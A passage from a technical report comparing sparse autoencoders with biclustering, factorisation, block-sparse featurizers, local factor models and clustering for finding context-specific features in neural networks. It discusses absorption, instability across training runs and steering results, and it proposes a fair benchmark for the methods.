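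To test steering, the team amplified each feature while the model continued the words "I think that". A language model rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how strongly they expressed the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best of 14 combinations of steering strength and sign. The factorisation beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested, and often matched or beat difference in means. But its average scores in Llama were 0.10 in the first layer and 0.45 in the best one. A concept rating of 0.25 with perfect fluency gives a score of about 0.45, so most features probably steered the text weakly.

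The study also found overlapping groups of neurons, with the features for the seven days of the week sharing a core. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying this core raised the logits (the model's scores for each token before it converts them to probabilities) of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others.

These results suggest that small groups of neurons can be as useful as SAE latents, at least on a small data set. The public SAEs had to cover every kind of text, while the factorisation saw only sentences built around 20 concepts. The small SAEs saw the same sentences as the factorisation, but the team found them hard to train. The team trained 252 of them and frequently got latents that were active too often or never. Nobody knows whether the factorisation would still do better than SAEs with thousands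 of features on ordinary text. Barez and colleagues note that large-scale comparisons remain limited.

### Splitting and absorption

When an SAE gets larger, one latent may split into several. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. A less useful split can produce a latent that responds to the word "bank" in any context. The inputs that activate a latent therefore depend on the dictionary size as well as the network. Biclustering has a similar problem, since a stricter threshold gives smaller biclusters.

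Absorption is worse for anyone looking for context-specific features, because it can create false ones. A latent for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because another latent, specific to "short", includes part of the first latent's direction.

This lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the direction for "starts with S" is (1, 0), the direction for the word "short" is (0, 1), and the activation on "short" is their sum, (1, 1). Two separate latents would each need a strength of 1, for a total of 2. If the "short" latent points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can reconstruct the activation just as well by itself, with a strength of 1.41, so the penalty is smaller. The encoder can switch the S latent off for this word, for instance by computing the first coordinate minus the second, which is 1 on other S words and 0 on "short".

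An analyst who looks at the inputs that activate the S latent might conclude that the network treats "short" differently from other S words. A linear probe trained to detect the first letter can test this. Absorption is likely where the probe responds strongly, the S latent is inactive, and a different latent is active and points partly in the probe's direction.

A search such as LAS doesn't create this incentive, because an input can join several biclusters without penalty. FABIA and SSLB do penalise strengths, so absorption could happen with them too.

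### Disagreement between training runs

Training the same SAE twice on the same data with different random seeds often reproduces fewer than half of the latents, according to Barez and colleagues. Frequent and clear features tend to be stable, but rare or context-specific ones, the kind this report is about, vary substantially. Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders had the same weakness, especially with the larger dictionary.

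One cause is that several sparse combinations can produce the same activation when the directions are close together, as with the two ways of representing "short". The choice of σ also affects consistency. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) cites evidence that SAEs with the ReLU function, which only sets negative values to zero, are more consistent than some that keep a fixed number of the largest strengths. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that SAEs can behave alike without having reproducible features, so good performance doesn't show that the features are reproducible.

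SSLB runs on the mouse data agreed poorly with each other, so biclustering may be no more stable than sparse autoencoders. Semi-nonnegative factorisation had similar average scores with three ways of choosing the starting values, but it may not have found the same features each time.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Automatic labels for SAE latents can score about as well on a transformer with random weights as on a trained one, so a latent that activates on a recognisable kind of text may reflect nothing the network learned.

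*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values were only modestly worse than fully trained SAEs at preserving the model's predictions. When a classifier used the five best latents to detect a concept, the frozen versions trailed fully trained SAEs by only 3% to 8%. A version whose decoder directions could move slightly from their random starting points matched and sometimes beat fully trained ReLU SAEs at preserving predictions.

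So these scores are weak evidence about whether the directions correspond to features of the network. They also don't show that trained latents are meaningless, because a large random dictionary can contain some useful directions by chance.

### Strengths of SAEs

SAEs have a large advantage in scale. They can learn tens of thousands of latents from billions of tokens, while the largest semi-nonnegative factorisation in the study above had 500 features and used 873 sentences.

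SAEs also cover more of the network's activity. An SAE approximates every activation vector, whereas the neuron groups of Shilov and colleagues passed their tests on 10.3% of prompts. These results aren't directly comparable, because approximating an activation is easier than passing a causal test. Errors accumulate when reconstructions replace many layers. Barez and colleagues describe an 18-layer transformer in which cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs, replaced every MLP block. The model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts.

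SAEs also handle new inputs more easily, since a factorisation has to solve an optimisation problem for each one. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) gives the problem for semi-nonnegative factorisation, which in the notation used here is to find the strengths z ≥ 0 that minimise

‖x − Lz‖² + λ × Σ z_k

Optimising feature strengths separately for each input takes more computation, but can improve them. Barez and colleagues report that classical dictionary learning, which works this way, sometimes produces better dictionaries than sparse autoencoders.

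Simple supervised methods often beat SAEs at detecting and steering concepts known in advance. Defenders of SAEs reply that this is the wrong use for them, and that they are best at finding things nobody has thought to label, as *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends. Finding such things is also the main reason to use biclustering, so the two methods are alternatives for the same task.

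### Repairs to the SAE

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder to use matching pursuit, which picks one latent at a time, subtracts its contribution, and picks the next from what remains. Suppose two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (2.4, 1.8), which is 3 times the second direction. An encoder that compares the activation with each direction separately gives the first latent a strength of 2.4, although its feature is absent. Matching pursuit picks the second latent, which accounts for the whole activation, so the first stays at zero. This lets the dictionary contain similar directions for features that occur in different contexts.

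Barez and colleagues describe another repair, which fine-tunes a language model together with its SAE while forcing the decoder directions to be at right angles. This makes the features easier to recover reliably, but they belong to the altered model, and fine-tuning could have changed the features of the original.

Combining several training runs is simpler but takes more computation. It can remove latents that appear in only one run, though some of those may be real features of rare contexts.

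### Block-sparse featurizers

An SAE gives each feature a single direction. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes a block-sparse featurizer, which gives each feature a small group of directions. Its blocks are these groups of dictionary directions, not submatrices of the activation matrix.

The reconstruction is a sum over groups:

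x ≈ Σ z_g D_g

Here D_g contains the b directions of group g, and z_g contains their b strengths, which can be positive or negative. In two of the three versions, only the k groups with the largest overall strength ‖z_g‖ stay active on each input. The overall strength indicates whether a feature is present, and the individual strengths indicate its variety. In an image model, for example, one group represented arches, and its strengths varied smoothly from the bottom of an arch to the top.

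Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, first tested their method on synthetic data made by adding a few curved shapes, such as circles and spheres. The method's three versions recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each shape, close to the limit of 99%, while an SAE recovered about 53%. The test favoured the method because the data followed its assumptions. They report that the method still did better when one of its groups was compared with the SAE's best several directions.

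Fel and colleagues compared the methods on a real network by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the activations to a fixed accuracy. These bits encode which groups are active, their strengths, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary. Grouping greatly reduces the number of bits needed to specify what is active. Choosing 5 of 1,000 groups with 4 directions each takes 43 bits, while choosing any 20 of 4,000 separate directions takes 178. On DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, groups of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Even with 16 directions allowed per group, the average group effectively used about three.

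An SAE can make one varied feature look like many context-specific ones. In the early image model InceptionV1, different SAE latents responded to curves at different angles, but a single group covered all the angles.

Groups can also hide a difference between contexts. In the code-and-prose example, where v = u on code and v = −u on prose, an SAE needs four directions. With signed strengths, two one-direction groups are enough, one for code and one for prose. But a single group of two directions would fit both contexts equally well, and its overall strength would not distinguish them. Like an SAE, the method doesn't select a small set of units. The results so far come from vision models, and Fel, Kowal and Byun expect other domains to need different assumptions.

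### Local factor models

A local factor model divides activation space into regions and describes the variation within each one separately. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted such models to the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with 1,000 to 32,000 regions and 100 million activations. An activation in region k has the form

x = μ_k + W_k z + noise

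where μ_k is the centre of the region and W_k contains ten directions of variation. This matches the idea of units that vary together only on some inputs. In the code-and-prose example, one region could have the direction (1, 1) and another the direction (1, −1), with the same centre. Training might still miss them, because it starts from k-means clusters, and k-means can't separate two groups with the same centre.

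The models did well on a benchmark that tests methods for linking part of a representation to a variable, such as the continent of a place. The benchmark intervenes on that part and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. All the methods used labelled examples to select the part. The table shows the percentage of correct results. The supervised method is distributed alignment search, which learns the relevant directions from labels.

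| Model and variable | Principal components | SAE | Local factor model | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple-choice position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
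| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama, multiple-choice position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The local factor models beat the SAEs on every row. When the team allowed only the region centres in Gemma, the results for continent, language and country hardly changed, but the result for multiple-choice position fell from 80% to 39%. So knowing which region an activation is in is enough for some variables, while others depend on variation within the region. A search that looks only for units active in a context could miss the variables that depend on this variation.

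Steering with region centres gave about twice the median score of steering with SAEs in Gemma and about a third more in Llama, except at one Llama layer. Telling the model what to write about still worked better. The team judged 96% of the local factor models' decompositions interpretable, measured by size of contribution, compared with 29% for SAEs. These percentages are hard to compare because annotators judged variation within regions by comparing neighbouring activations, while a language model judged the SAE latents from existing descriptions.

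The main weakness of the local factor model is that it handles overlapping regions poorly. The probabilities that an activation belongs to each region add up to one, so the model treats regions as alternatives. For example, a word in a code comment belongs to both a program and an English sentence, and a single region has to describe the combination. On Fel and colleagues' synthetic shapes, which add together, the model recovered only 38% of the variance. Adding the regions' contributions raised this to 88%, but the altered method is no longer a coherent statistical model.

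### Plain clustering

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) compared directions from k-means with those from an early SAE on 50,000 image activations. By its measure, the k-means directions were easier to interpret than the SAE's, which were easier to interpret than single neurons. The SAE was a simple design, so this doesn't show that k-means would beat a current one.

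Clustering can also use SAE latents as columns. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) clustered about 8,000 inputs by their latents' activations or effects. This method groups rows using all the columns and puts each input in only one cluster. Such clustering can miss a context that affects only a few columns, as the six-by-six table at the start showed.

### Groups of latents that are active together

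If an SAE splits one feature into many latents, grouping those latents may recover it. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) grouped latents from Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 16,384 latents per layer. For each prompt, they took the five strongest latents at every token in every layer. They linked latents in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9, and discarded latents active on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus. They treated the remaining connected groups as modules.

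The correlation threshold is less strict than it sounds. If two latents are active on only one token of a prompt, and it is the same token, their correlation is exactly 1 however strongly each one activates. Many links therefore probably show only that two latents responded to the same token, and the real evidence comes from the causal tests.

In those tests, only two or three modules per prompt usually had a large effect. Deng and colleagues removed the module for something in the prompt and amplified the module for something else. For example, when they asked about China's language but replaced the China module with the Nigeria module, the model gave "English" a probability of 71%. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that fitted the amplified module:

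| What the intervention changed | Country facts | Translation | Changing verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept, such as China to Nigeria | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| The relation, such as capital to language | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The method almost never switched the model to producing a verb's synonym, antonym or past tense. The country results are impressive, but the team chose those modules by checking which ones changed the predictions sensibly when removed, and also tuned the steering strength. The prompts in the steering test were worded differently from those that produced the modules, so the effects don't depend on one template.

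A module shared by several prompts about China is much like a bicluster whose columns are latents. But Deng and colleagues supplied the contexts themselves, using 10 countries, 11 words and 8 verbs. A biclustering algorithm would have to find such contexts from the matrix of latents.

### A fair test

A direct comparison would run every method on the same MLP activations from one layer, fitting on one set of documents and testing on another. It should include an SAE, at least two biclustering algorithms, semi-nonnegative factorisation, and k-means as a baseline that needs little compute.

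Planting known features in the data would show how well each method recovers them. *Rectified Factor Networks* (2015) reports a simple test of this kind, which compared factor models with denoising autoencoders and other methods on 100 by 100 synthetic matrices. The small biclusters had 3 to 8 rows and columns, and the large ones had 20 to 30. For a neural network, adding the patterns to real activations would be better. Some patterns should involve ten units and others every unit, so that the test includes both the small patterns that suit biclustering and the dense directions that suit SAEs. The test should also vary how often features occur together, because *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) shows that its SAE training algorithm can recover all the features only if they co-occur less often than a critical threshold.

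Planted features can't show what the network uses, so the test also needs natural features with known labels, such as programming languages, verb agreement and the word "an". If the evaluation uses written descriptions, it should use the same number of examples for each method, drawn from a similar share of the method's active inputs, because the top 20 of 100,000 inputs will look more alike than the top 20 of 40.

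Description length would make dictionaries of different kinds comparable, but the result depends on the number of inputs. If each weight takes 8 bits, a dense direction in a layer of 14,336 units takes 114,688 bits, while a direction on 50 units takes about 876, including 476 to record which units they are. Spread over a million inputs, a dictionary of 16,384 dense directions adds about 1,880 bits per input, while one with the same number of sparse directions adds about 14. Over ten billion inputs, the dense dictionary adds only 0.2 bits per input. The test should therefore fix the number of inputs in advance and report the bits used for the dictionary separately.

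Each method should first compute strengths on the new documents in its usual way. Then the same optimiser should compute strengths for every dictionary, including the SAE's. If the SAE improves a lot with the shared optimiser, the problem is its encoder and not its directions.

The whole procedure should run again on activations shuffled by excerpt, separately for each unit, and with several random seeds. For the ablations, subtracting each feature's own contribution, z_k times its weights, would be fairer than setting a bicluster's units to zero while removing only one latent's contribution. The resulting damage should be compared with the damage from subtracting random vectors of the same length, and it should be concentrated on new inputs from the feature's context.

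| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| At equal description length, biclusters match more natural features, recur across seeds, and have effects concentrated in their contexts | Biclustering |
| The SAE matches more natural features, including rare ones, and passes the same seed and ablation tests | The SAE |
| Biclusters win on planted patterns with few units but lose on natural features | The SAE, since natural features probably involve more units than biclustering assumes |
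| The SAE describes more of the activations, but biclusters have stronger and more specific effects | The SAE for a broad survey, biclustering for studying particular behaviours |
| The two find different natural features, and both sets pass the ablation tests | Using both |
| K-means does as well as either | K-means |
| A method's features score as well on shuffled activations as on real ones | Not that method |
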